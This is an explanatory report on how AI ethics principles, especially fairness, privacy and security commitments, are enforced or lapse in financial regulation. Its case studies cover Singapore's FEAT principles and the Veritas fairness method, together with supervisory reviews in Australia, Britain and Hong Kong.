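# Which commitments in AI principles are enforced and which lapse

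## What do AI principles promise, and how can one tell whether a promise is enforced?

AI principles are public statements of the values that should guide people who build or use artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, professional associations and international bodies have issued hundreds of them, most since 2016. Few are legally binding. Lawyers class them as soft law, which sets expectations that a government cannot directly enforce, unlike hard law such as statutes and regulations.

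A standard example is the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD adopted them in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024 to cover general-purpose and generative systems. They now have 47 adherents, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The five principles cover inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The text is an example of multi-value principles, meaning a single document that commits firms to several distinct values. Singapore's central bank wrote a set for the financial industry, and in 2023 leading AI developers gave the White House a similarly varied list of voluntary commitments.

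An organization that adopts a set of AI principles endorses them all at once. At a bank, however, different departments secure systems, protect customer data, test models for bias and cut energy use. These tasks also have different costs and fall under different laws, so the bank may keep some of the promises and let others lapse.

### How often each value appears

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) is one of the two counts usually cited for the first wave of AI principles. It examined 36 documents and sorted 47 principles into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. The environment has no theme of its own.

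A year earlier, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) had read 84 documents, 19 of them from private companies and 18 from government agencies. Transparency appeared most often, in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Privacy appeared in 47, sustainability in 14, and solidarity, which covers matters such as a safety net for displaced workers, in 6. Security was counted together with safety and the general avoidance of harm, a group that appeared in 60 documents, so it has no figure of its own. These numbers don't suggest that issuers ranked fairness below privacy or security.

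Much of the apparent agreement among AI principles comes from broad headings. Jobin and colleagues, for example, put accessibility, diversity and the right to challenge a decision under fairness. They also found that private companies wrote much less about discrimination, the term with a settled legal meaning, than about fairness or bias.

Social goals are promises of benefit beyond the firm's customers, such as public education, help for workers, inclusion or environmental protection. How common they appear depends even more on how a survey groups them. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) puts the common good, sustainability and well-being in a single row, which 15 of 21 guidelines address, close behind the 17 each for privacy and fairness. Jobin and colleagues counted such goals separately and found that general promises to do good were still fairly common (41 of 84), but the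 environment fell near the bottom. Because issuers rarely define the good they promise, as Jobin and colleagues also note, a pledge to benefit humanity is hard to break.

Later reviews have found much the same. A meta-analysis in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) again ranks transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness highest, although one of the reviews it draws on, which covered 70 guidelines, does not place fairness in the top three.

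The order looks different in documents closer to law. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 US federal documents on AI, enacted and proposed, with activity between January 2020 and January 2026. For each of 24 risks on a list drawn up at MIT, it records whether a document mentioned the risk and whether the document set out detailed measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more. The same list underlies *The AI risk repository* (2024), a survey of published frameworks that classify AI risks, so the two can be compared roughly.

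| Value | 84 ethics guidelines (2019) | Published risk frameworks (2024) | 684 US federal documents (2026): mentions | Of these, with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 68 (81%) | 63% | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 56% | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Security | 60 (71%), with safety | 34% | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Environment | 14 (17%) | 38% | 38 (6%) | 2 |

The federal documents mention unfair discrimination about a quarter as often as the security of AI systems. Including a separate category, for systems that work less well for some groups of people, would raise the discrimination count by at most 84 documents, and it would still be lower than the count for privacy. But drafters who mentioned discrimination were the most likely to attach detailed measures, doing so 43% of the time, compared with 26% for privacy, 22% for security and 5% for environmental harm.

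The table supports the conclusion that how often a value appears in principles is a poor guide to how often it appears in official texts on AI. It does not prove that Washington dropped fairness. National security comes up in 415 of the 684 documents, which tilts the whole set towards protection against attack. The underlying archive also generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about AI, which in the United States include the main statutes against discrimination in lending and employment. Finally, a language model coded the documents after a trial against human reviewers on just six documents, and MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which presents results from the same archive, warns that such models tend to report coverage where there is little.

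### From a statement to a penalty

A value can reach four stages. Take a lender that uses a model to decide who gets credit.

1. The lender, or a body it belongs to, states the value in a principle: "our AI will treat customers fairly."
2. An authority turns the value into a specific duty. Lenders must test every credit model once a year for disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule or model that is neutral on its face, whatever the intent.
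3. A supervisor examines whether lenders do it. What the supervisor then reports is a supervisory finding, whether or not a penalty follows.
4. An authority or a court penalises a lender that skipped the test or ignored the result.

Enforcement, in the strict sense, means that an authority or court responds to a broken commitment by making the firm pay or change its conduct. Fines and orders to withdraw a model count equally, but a supervisor's request for documents does not count, although it may lead to a fine or an order.

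Not every case goes through the stages in order. A court can penalize the use of a discriminatory credit model under a general equality statute that never mentions AI, without any prior examination. A supervisor can also assess firms against sectoral guidance, meaning the expectations on AI issued by the authority for one industry or field, before that guidance is binding. The stages are still useful because each needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence from a lower stage does not show that a commitment has reached a higher one. The first stage requires the text of a principle, the second a rulebook, the third an examiner's report and the fourth a decision.

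Most principles of the first wave seem to have stopped at the first stage. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected 634 soft-law programs on AI from 2001 to 2019, and reported in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even that share overstates enforcement, because the mechanisms listed in *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same database, include staff training, internal committees, a budget and a sympathetic executive as well as verification by third parties. Training may well improve a firm's conduct, but it adds no penalty for breaking a promise.

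A larger review of principles, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), covers 200 guidelines. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, 96% of them described values, 2% recommended practical methods for applying those values, and 4.5% proposed legally binding rules. International bodies have also relied mostly on non-binding instruments. The European Union's AI Act is the only regulation among the 13 instruments from 2018 to 2025 in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026).

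*Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on AI regulation, notes that many organisations used their own guidance to argue against binding law and gave little account of how they enforced it. Jobin and colleagues found that AI principles also left it unclear who should oversee compliance and which value should prevail when two conflict. For example, a developer may need more personal data to reduce a model's bias, while the model's users want to give less. If a document doesn't say which value takes priority, a firm can favour either one and still claim to follow the principles.

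### Five ways a commitment can lapse

A commitment lapses when it loses force it had gained. Lapses take five forms, which the lender's annual test can illustrate.

- Repeal: the authority that made the rule revokes it. A new parliament strikes the annual test from the statute.
- Deletion: the issuer of a voluntary text removes the promise. The lender takes the sentence about fair treatment out of its published AI policy.
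- Weakening: the promise stays but demands less. "Must test every year" becomes "should consider testing where appropriate".
- Postponement: the duty stays but its start moves. Lenders who were to begin testing in January get two more years.
- Non-enforcement: the text does not change at all, and the supervisor stops asking for the results.

Outsiders can notice some kinds of lapse much more easily than others. A repeal has a date and usually a public debate. A company can delete a sentence from its website overnight, and only someone who kept the old page can prove it. Detecting a weakened commitment requires comparing two versions line by line, and some judgement, since a rewrite may tighten one clause while loosening another. Postponement is easy to see but hard to classify. A delay of some months may give firms time to prepare, while a third delay in a row looks more like gradual repeal.

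Non-enforcement is the hardest to establish, because an absence of penalties may only mean that firms obeyed. Showing it requires evidence that breaches occurred and the authority did not act on them, or that the authority closed its cases, lost its staff or announced that it would stop looking for breaches. A record built from changes in texts will therefore include many repeals but undercount rules that stayed in the text but were no longer enforced.

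### What a count of penalties can hide

The share of breaches that authorities penalise is a better measure of which values they enforce than the number of penalties. Suppose that over five years firms commit 200 privacy breaches and 10 fairness breaches, and a regulator penalises 10 of the privacy breaches and 2 of the fairness breaches. Privacy breaches lead to five times as many penalties, but a fairness breach is four times as likely to be penalised (20% against 5%).

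If P is the number of privacy breaches and F the number of fairness breaches, the penalty rates are 10/P and 2/F, and fairness has the higher rate whenever P is more than five times F. But nobody knows P or F. A stolen customer file is often discovered because someone offers it for sale or because the law obliges the firm to report the theft. An applicant turned down by a model sees only the refusal. To discover that the model is unfair, somebody has to compare many applicants by group, and usually only the lender has the data. If 90 further fairness breaches in the example went unnoticed, the true total is 100, the fairness rate falls to 2%, and privacy again has the higher rate, even though the number of penalties is still twelve.

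A low number of penalties can be a sign that enforcement is working, because firms that expect to be penalized tend to comply.

A single case often involves several values, so the count for each value depends on how cases are classified. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose about AI risk, and its coding rules allow only one primary risk per incident. If recruitment software infers applicants' ethnicity from their photographs and ranks them by it, it both violates their privacy and discriminates against them, but a rule like this would count only one of the two. Classification affects small categories most. If one of the ten privacy penalties in the example also punished unfair treatment, counting it under both headings would raise the fairness count by half and leave the privacy count unchanged. The counts also depend on the authority's powers.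 An agency that can act only under data-protection law will record an unfair algorithm as a data-protection case, whatever its objection to the algorithm.

Supervisors also do much of their work in private. US banking agencies treat their examination reports as confidential and bar banks from publishing them. If a bank rebuilds a credit model because examiners objected to it, the rule has been enforced, but no list of penalties will include the case. A public tally therefore probably understates enforcement most in closely supervised industries such as banking.

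Firms and governments may do more or less than they publish. A lender may test for bias without mentioning it, or publish a testing policy that its engineers ignore. Gutierrez and Marchant could count only the mechanisms that programs mention in public, and Hung and colleagues caution that a detailed document may still have little practical effect. Evidence about conduct has to come from people with inside access, such as examiners, auditors, litigants who obtain internal records, and employees who speak up. Lawsuits and leaks overrepresent firms where something has already gone wrong. A thematic review, in which a supervisor examines one subject across several firms at once, is less prone to that bias because the supervisor can choose the firms before it knows what it will find. Its choice of firms can still bias the results, and its published report may not name them.

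## What became of Singapore's fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency principles?

Singapore has used thematic reviews to follow up its own AI principles, and few other AI principles have such a long documented record. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with the industry on principles to promote fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT. A consortium of firms then designed a test for the principles. MAS reviewed how firms handled fairness, later reviewed banks' AI more generally, and in October 2026 issued guidelines on AI risk that take effect in two steps, in 2027 and 2028.

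### The 2018 text

FEAT consists of 14 short principles, of which five concern accountability, four fairness, three transparency and two ethics. All 14 appear in an annex to FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on access to finance. The principles apply to decisions firms make with AI or data analytics, so they also cover traditional statistical credit scores.

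The four fairness principles ask for the following.

1. The firm's AI-driven decisions do not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups, unless the firm can justify those decisions.
2. The firm can justify any personal attributes that it uses as inputs.
3. The firm regularly checks its data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to minimise unintentional bias.
4. The firm regularly reviews the decisions, so that models behave as it designed and intended.

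The first two principles depend on justification but don't specify who must accept it, so a bank in Singapore could meet the wording of FEAT by deciding for itself that its decisions are justified. Where disparate-impact law applies, a lender may also defend a disparity, but it has to persuade a court or an agency.

The two ethics principles have even less substance, because neither adds a standard that the firm did not already have. Under one, the firm's use of AI should match its own ethical standards, values and codes of conduct. Under the other, AI-driven decisions should meet at least the ethical standards that apply to human decisions.

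Under the principles on internal accountability, someone with authority should approve the use of AI, the board should know about it, and the firm should answer for models it buys as well as those it builds. Under those on external accountability, customers should be able to ask about a decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed, and the reviewer should consider any relevant data they supply once the firm has verified it. The transparency principles say that firms should tell the public that they use AI and, on request, explain to customers what data went into a decision and how the decision may affect them.

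FEAT covers several values, but none of its 14 principles covers security or the protection of personal data as such, the two values most often suspected of crowding out fairness. Other rules in Singapore already dealt with both, and this mattered more than their absence from FEAT.

### How Veritas turned fairness into a test

In 2019 MAS convened Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and AI firms, to work out how a firm could apply the principles. The consortium began with fairness. *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (McCalman, 2021) describes its method and was published by the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research group that helped to write the method. The people who design and run an AI system answer 18 questions about it, and an independent assessor then judges how far the system meets the four fairness principles.

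Researchers have proposed many mathematical measures of fairness, and each reflects an ethical position about what people owe one another. McCalman explains that the consortium therefore left the definition out of the method and asked the system's owners to "stake a claim". The owners work out whom the system may harm or benefit, state a fairness objective, choose a measure that fits it and supply evidence that the system meets it. The assessor can then check the system against that objective without having to decide whether the objective was right.

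A made-up example shows how much that first choice matters. A bank tests a credit model on the records of 1,500 past borrowers, so it already knows who repaid.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 1,000 | 500 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 800 | 400 |
| Of these, the model approves | 720 | 288 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, the model approves | 30 | 12 |

*Choose an objective.* The bank decides that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan, whatever their gender.

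*Choose a measure.* It takes the share of good borrowers whom the model approves, and compares the two groups.

The model approves 720 of 800 good male borrowers (90%) and 288 of 400 good female borrowers (72%), a gap of 18 percentage points.

*Justify.* The bank finds that the model gives weight to years of unbroken employment, which counts against anyone who took time off to raise children. It retrains the model without that input. The new version approves 712 of the good male borrowers (89%) and 340 of the good female ones (85%), so the gap shrinks to 4 points. But it also approves 56 borrowers who defaulted, up from 42.

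The bank has to decide whether avoiding 14 bad loans justifies turning down 52 women who would have repaid. The new model would approve those women but turn down 8 more men who would have repaid, for a net gain of 44 good loans. If a good loan earns *e* and a default costs *c*, the new model is more profitable only when 44*e* is greater than 14*c*, meaning that a default costs less than about 3.1 times what a good loan earns. Defaults usually cost far more than that, so the bank could keep the old model, cite the losses as its justification and still claim to follow the first fairness principle.

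The bank could also have avoided the problem at the outset by declaring that approved men and approved women should be equally likely to repay. Of the 750 men the original model approved, 720 repaid, or 96%. Of the 300 women it approved, 288 repaid, also 96%. The gap on this measure is zero, so the same model passes on the same data.

This flexibility is a limitation, but the method needs it to work across a whole industry. McCalman acknowledges other limits. Standard measures count every harm as equal, although losing a credit card hurts a customer who is short of money much more than a rich one. Large banks also run hundreds of models and could not fully assess each one, so the method recommends less detailed assessments for lower-risk models and none for some.

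Outsiders saw the method applied only to synthetic or public data. Publishing a real assessment would have exposed a bank's priorities and customer profiles to its competitors, so the banks tested their own systems in private. The Gradient Institute hoped that firms would begin to publish their results, but the assessments were voluntary.

In February 2022 the consortium, by then 27 firms, completed its set of assessment methods. It published five white papers, an improved fairness method, a checklist for all of FEAT and an open-source toolkit, according to an MAS release on Mondo Visione, a financial news site. The consortium assessed ethics together with accountability instead of giving it a separate method.

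### What MAS saw inside firms

MAS had already run a thematic review of selected banks and insurers in 2021, as the consulting firm Deloitte notes, and on 30 June 2022 it published a paper on fairness. DataGuidance's *Singapore* reports that MAS examined whether firms' policies and governance met the fairness objectives in FEAT, and how well the firms carried them out when using AI. Fairness had thus reached the third stage, examination by a supervisor, less than four years after MAS issued the principles and while they were still voluntary.

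The next review, in mid-2024, covered only banks and examined all of their model risk management, the controls they use to list, test, approve and monitor models. MAS published the results that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). MAS wanted to collect good practices for other firms to copy, so the paper does not name or grade banks or report any breaches. It gives frequencies only in words such as "most" and "a few". Because the paper focuses on good practices, it probably makes the average bank's controls look better than they are.

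On fairness, MAS found that most banks make a formal assessment when an AI system could significantly affect individuals. They usually follow four steps:

- They draw up a list of protected attributes, such as gender, race and age.
- They check whether a model uses any of these, or close stand-ins for them, and so identify the groups at risk.
- "Where necessary", they measure how far the model disadvantages those groups.
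- "Where necessary", they justify keeping the attributes, for instance by comparing the model's performance with and without them.

Veritas has clearly influenced these banks, and MAS mentions the consortium's toolkit as a source of measures. But Veritas begins with the people a system may harm, whereas the banks begin with the model's inputs. In the example above, a bank that did not recognise unbroken employment as a stand-in for gender could stop at the second step and miss the 18-point gap. It might still find the gap through its robustness tests, which *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* says may include comparing how well a model works for different groups of customers.

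The amount of attention that the paper gives to each value can be set out roughly as follows.

| Subject | Space in the 2024 paper | What MAS reports |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and stability | Eight paragraphs | Banks "placed heavy focus" on it |
| Data management | A section with eight listed practices | All banks have extra standards for data used in AI |
| Explainability | Three paragraphs | All banks have added it to their development standards |
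| Fairness | Three paragraphs | Most banks assess it, for uses with a significant effect on individuals |
| Ethics | No section | Most banks cover it in central statements of principle |
| Security | No general section; one paragraph on data security in generative AI | Mostly left to existing rules |

Fairness gets as much space as explainability, so length doesn't by itself suggest neglect. The difference between "all" and "most" needs careful interpretation, because all banks have a section on explainability in a written standard, while most carry out fairness assessments, which is more demanding. Many banking models, such as those that forecast cash machine withdrawals, also have little to do with fairness to individuals.

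A better reason to think that explainability is less likely to lapse than fairness is that banks need it themselves. Developers use explainability techniques to catch a model that has memorised its training data and will fail on new customers. Robustness protects the bank's money even more directly. A fairness test mainly protects applicants, and as the example showed, acting on the result can cost the bank money.

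*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* also discusses fairness outside the three paragraphs devoted to it. It reports that banks check training data for bias, record the results of fairness assessments in a model's documentation and generally include fairness among the measures they monitor after launch. Fairness was harder to check in generative AI in 2024, because banks relied mostly on models from outside suppliers, who might not disclose their training data, and had no established way to assess whether the output was fair. Most banks responded by keeping a person involved and not letting customers use such systems directly.

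Of the other FEAT values, internal accountability fared well. Banks had set up committees across departments, compiled inventories of their AI, and named owners for each model. The paper hardly covers external accountability. It mentions that someone refused a financial service may ask for reasons, but not that a customer has a right to appeal or to have a decision reviewed. This does not prove that banks abandoned complaints procedures, since a paper on model risk would not normally cover them. Still, MAS's most detailed published account of AI in banks omits the part of FEAT that a customer could have used.

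### The guidelines of October 2026

MAS said in the 2024 paper that it was considering guidance for all financial firms. It issued a proposal on 13 November 2025 to complement FEAT, not replace it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. The draft covered board oversight, systems for finding and rating AI risks, controls over an AI system's life cycle, and the staff and technology to support them.

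Fairness was one of the life cycle controls. Another law firm's summary, Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), lists it alongside data management, testing and cybersecurity. Ethics was not one of the controls, though banks used the word "ethical" in their statements of principle. Its omission removed little of substance, because the two ethics principles had only ever referred firms back to their own codes.

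In March 2026 MAS published a toolkit it had developed with a group of 24 firms and other partners. The toolkit's handbook expressly builds on FEAT and contains 17 broad recommendations, each with suggested practices. Hogan Lovells' client guide, *From principles to practice*, describes both the toolkit and the draft guidelines as non-binding, but expects MAS to start assessing AI governance in routine inspections. The guide lists seven life cycle controls and leaves out fairness. The list is explicitly partial, so the omission is better evidence of what the lawyers thought their clients would worry about than of what the draft contains.

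The final guidelines followed on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, and firms may adapt them to their own risks. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists MAS's key expectations as clear accountability, risk management across the life cycle, control of third-party AI, and measures proportionate to the risk. Accountability is the only FEAT value named in that list.

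Firms should meet the expectations in two of the guidelines' sections from 7 October 2027 and those in two more by 7 October 2028, according to *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, identifies the first two sections as oversight and risk management systems, and the other two as life cycle controls and capabilities. If fairness is still one of the life cycle controls, as it was in the proposal, it has the same 2028 date as testing, data management and AI-specific cybersecurity, and MAS did not single it out for delay.

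The wait matters more for fairness than for security or privacy. MAS left technology and cyber risk out of *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* because existing notices, guidelines and papers already applied. MAS notices are legally binding, unlike its guidelines, and banks are subject to notices on technology risk and cyber hygiene. Personal data is covered by a statute, the Personal Data Protection Act. A bank that secures its credit model badly in 2027 may therefore already be breaking a binding rule, but if it never tests that model for bias, only the FEAT principles apply until a further expectation starts a year later.

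MAS has also given security much separate attention. It published a paper on cyber threats from generative AI in July 2024. Two years later it formed a taskforce with the Association of Banks in Singapore to prepare for the risks frontier AI models pose to banks' systems, as Tan reports. CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* (2026) adds that MAS planned to set expectations on quantum computing, another security threat, later in the year. Security started with more law behind it than fairness did and kept gaining institutions of its own, but none of this shows that MAS took staff or time away from fairness.

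### Has anyone paid a penalty?

FEAT was voluntary and the guidelines are non-binding, so MAS could hardly fine a bank for breaching either one alone. It would need a breach of some other rule, and would probably cite that rule in the published case. Hogan Lovells traces the framework from 2018 to 2026 and mentions no penalties. This is consistent with the framework's design, but it is weak evidence because the source is a guide to new guidance, not a search of enforcement records.

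MAS can still press a bank about a missing fairness assessment and consider its answer when judging how well the bank manages risk, but it does this in private, so applicants whom the bank's model rejected will not hear about it.

### Absorbed or diluted?

On one reading, fairness succeeded by becoming routine. Banks already had people who tested models for financial risk, and the designers of the Veritas method meant it to fit into their work. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* suggests that this happened at the banks MAS visited. Some have mapped their AI principles to particular controls, and each control to the department responsible for it. A validator or auditor can notice a missing entry in a model's documentation even if nobody has read the principle on a website for years. The controls can also stay in place after whoever introduced them loses interest.

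The opposite reading is that fairness was weakened when it became one risk among many. Model risk management was built to protect the bank. When MAS introduces the dangers of AI in the 2024 paper, it lists financial, operational, regulatory and reputational risks, and mentions customers mainly as a source of complaints. When banks rate a model, they combine its effect on customers with its complexity and how much they rely on it. They then use the rating to decide how closely to review the model. At most banks, a low-rated model gets a peer review, often by another team in the same unit, instead of independent validation. A simple model that turns down a few hundred people for small loans could get a low rating, even though the first fairness principle of 2018 made no exception for small numbers of people.

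The evidence on procedure favors the first reading. The principles could only have been diluted if they had once been stronger, and the 2018 text was voluntary, set no measure of fairness and accepted any disadvantage that a firm could justify. By 2024 most of the banks MAS reviewed had lists of protected attributes and formal assessments for the uses that mattered most. But the role of people outside the bank, such as customers who appeal, has become less prominent in MAS's later papers.

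A bank can complete all four steps and keep the model it started with, so completing them does not necessarily make decisions fairer for applicants. The number of credit models that banks have changed or withdrawn after a fairness assessment would be far more informative than another description of their procedures. MAS could ask for that number at its next inspection.

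## What do other financial supervisors find inside firms?

Supervisors in Australia, Britain and Hong Kong have also asked firms how they control AI. Their findings depend a good deal on the questions they asked. The most detailed account comes from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates how lenders, insurers and financial advisers treat their customers.

### Australia's review of 23 firms

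For *Beware the gap* (2024), the regulator ASIC collected details of 624 uses of AI from 23 licensees in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. Each use affected consumers, directly or indirectly, and was running or in development in December 2023. ASIC asked the licensees which risks they had identified for each use and how they dealt with them. It also read their policies, and met 12 of the licensees in June 2024. It did not test the outcomes of any individual system. The data is now three years old, and generative AI made up only 5% of the uses then in operation, so the results are better evidence of practice in 2023 than of practice today.

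The licensees' documents covered some values much better than others.

| Subject | Licensees with something in writing, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Privacy, security and data quality | Nearly all |
| Fairness, bias or discrimination | 12 |
| Telling consumers about the use of AI | 10 |
| A specific way to contest a decision involving AI | Apparently none, though some mentioned the idea |

Eleven licensees, or 48%, therefore had no AI policy that mentioned fairness. The first two rows are not quite comparable, because the privacy and security policies were general ones that also applied to AI, whereas ASIC counted fairness only where it appeared in policies, guidance or checklists about AI. A firm whose ordinary code of conduct forbids discrimination could be among the 11. The other 12 may also look better than they should, because some of their documents only stated principles and ASIC could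 not tell how staff applied them.

When describing a use of AI, very few licensees mentioned algorithmic bias or testing for it unprompted. When ASIC asked about bias specifically, more showed that they had considered it and taken steps against it, although one said it did not test for it. If ASIC had asked only an open question about risks, it would have reported a wider gap.

Some of the silence about bias was reasonable because many of the systems did work such as reading scanned forms, where bias matters less, and ASIC allows for this. It is harder to excuse the licensees that knew their data might be biased but did not appear to monitor for unequal results.

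ASIC's explanation is that some firms looked at risk from the business's point of view. Several used identity checks that a supplier had developed overseas. They recognised that a model might miss a fraudster and sent failed checks to staff for review. They did not mention that the model might wrongly fail some groups more often if its training data did not resemble the Australian population. Manual review helps customers who wait for it, but ASIC points out that a wrong output can also make people abandon a transaction without knowing that they could contest the output or that AI was involved.

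In another case, a licensee noticed that its model underestimated the risk of one group of customers and changed the settings, which raised the prices offered to that group. It kept using the new output, though it acknowledged that later assessments could have qualified some of these customers for a lower price. ASIC saw no sign that the licensee had considered its legal duty to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly". The change protected the firm's margins, and a monitoring system that compared predicted with actual losses would have recorded it as a success.

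Most licensees monitored their models, but many tested the output against business measures without looking for harm to consumers. When a model drifted, the better firms looked for the cause and checked how it had affected customers. Others just moved the thresholds until the results were back within their risk appetite.

Explainability had more support inside firms. One licensee used a model bought from an outside supplier to predict which applicants would default. About ten months after launch, an internal report to a senior committee called it a "black box". Nobody could explain which variables drove an applicant's score. The licensee kept using the model for several more months, then replaced it with a simpler one. The response was slow, and the scores could have led to people being refused credit in the meantime. Still, the firm found and fixed the problem because its own managers could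 not understand or properly monitor the model.

Firms did worse on transparency towards customers. One insurer, which ASIC does not name, sent claimants' documents, including sensitive personal information, to an outside company whose AI indexed them. It recognised that claimants might object but decided not to tell them specifically, reasoning that its privacy policy already disclosed sharing with third parties and that the data stayed in Australia. A firm can thus address privacy seriously without telling customers that AI is processing their files.

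Accountability is hard to judge from the review. Most licensees said that a human was "in the loop" for most of their models, but this could mean that a person made every decision with the model's help, saw only the exceptions, or tested the model from time to time.

ASIC's results look much weaker than those of the 2024 review in Singapore, where most banks formally assessed fairness. Singapore's specific guidance probably helped. But ASIC's sample also included insurers and advisers, some of which had barely started with AI, and ASIC was not looking mainly for good practices. The two reviews don't show how much of the difference the guidance explains.

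### What British firms worry about, and what they do

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator, have relied more on surveys. Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI* (2024) counts 118 respondents to the third survey, drawn from banks, insurers, lenders, investment firms, payment companies and market infrastructure.

That survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), did ask about bias. Four of the five risks that firms rated highest concerned data: privacy, quality, security, and bias and representativeness. So firms counted fairness, or at least the part of it that comes from skewed data, among their main concerns. But these ratings don't show whether firms test for bias. A firm may rate the risk high and never test for it, or rate it low because it tests thoroughly.

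techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) reports that respondents ranked cybersecurity as the top risk to the financial system as a whole. Fairness was unlikely to rank first on this measure. A credit model that turns down too many women harms those women, but it would have to fail on an enormous scale to threaten other banks, whereas an attack on a shared cloud provider could do so within hours.

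Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84% of firms had someone accountable for their AI framework. Most firms also named three or more accountable people or bodies, which may make it harder to tell who should have stopped a bad model.

The Bank of England published the fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version. Of the 196, 86% were using AI. Of the 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as making payments or approving customer outcomes.

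Of the 105 firms that took the full survey, 99 (94%) had a firmwide AI policy, set of principles or standard. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported leakage testing (presumably for confidential data escaping through an AI system) and periodic reviews. These figures suggest that about 46 firms had a policy without ongoing monitoring. The same arithmetic applies to leakage testing, so security controls can also be missing at firms that have a policy.

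Cyber risk was again the top systemic concern. About 57% of respondents rated the current danger of large-scale AI-related cyber exploitation as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe within one to three years. DIGIT gives no figure for bias or unfair treatment, so it does not show whether British firms have started testing for them since 2024.

When the survey opened, Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that participation was voluntary. Firms with controls to report are probably more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about them, so the true shares may well be lower. The two regulators warned against comparing the results directly with earlier years, because the respondents and the scope had changed.

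British firms' fears are typical. In a global survey published by a university team in 2026, the top perceived risk was data privacy and protection, named by 73% of respondents. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* adds that regulators worried more than the industry about hostile attacks on AI (57% against 50%) and about cyber and operational resilience (59% against 46%). AI vendors worried least about both. If supervisors ask most about what worries them most, many of their published findings will concern security, whatever firms do about fairness.

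### Fairness under another name

The FCA has declined to write rules specifically for AI. MPs criticised this approach, and in July 2026 the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance, as Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reports. Three months later it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervisory work.

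According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Fairness in Britain therefore comes under a general rule that applies whether or not a firm uses AI.

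The FCA can penalise a breach of the Duty, unlike a breach of a voluntary principle. But vulnerable customers, such as people who are ill or in debt, are not the same as the groups that discrimination law protects. An insurer could treat vulnerable customers well and still use a model that charges an ethnic minority more without justification. The insurer would then probably have a problem under equality law, but an examiner who looked only at the treatment of vulnerable customers could miss it.

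The Duty also works only if firms measure how customers fare. Investment Week's *FCA flags weak customer outcome focus in firms' monitoring frameworks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FCA found some firms' monitoring did not clearly focus on customer outcomes or the risk of harm. That review was not about AI, but ASIC had found nearly the same failing in the monitoring of AI models two years earlier, which suggests that firms carried an existing weakness over to AI.

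### Hong Kong's principles and its privacy checks

In November 2019, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, issued consumer-protection principles for banks' use of big data and AI. The principles cover governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy and protection. Another Hong Kong authority checked how firms handled personal data.

The city's privacy commissioner later carried out compliance checks under the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, a 1990s statute. The commissioner checked 28 organisations in a round that ended in February 2024 and 60 in 2025, from many industries besides finance. Of the 60, 24 collected or used personal data through AI, and 20 of those had assessed the effect on privacy beforehand. The commissioner found no breach of the Ordinance in either round.

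The commissioner's clean result covers one of the Monetary Authority's four headings and part of another, governance. It does not rule out a fairness problem with AI in Hong Kong, because the commissioner's job is to protect personal data. A lender can collect data lawfully, store it safely, and still use it to turn down one group far more often than another.

### Did AI principles produce the privacy and security controls?

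Older law explains most of these policies better than AI principles do. About half of ASIC's 23 licensees had changed their risk policies or procedures for AI, and most of the others said they relied on their existing ones. Nearly all 23 had policies on privacy and security, so roughly ten must have had such policies without adapting anything for AI. AI principles can hardly have been the reason for those.

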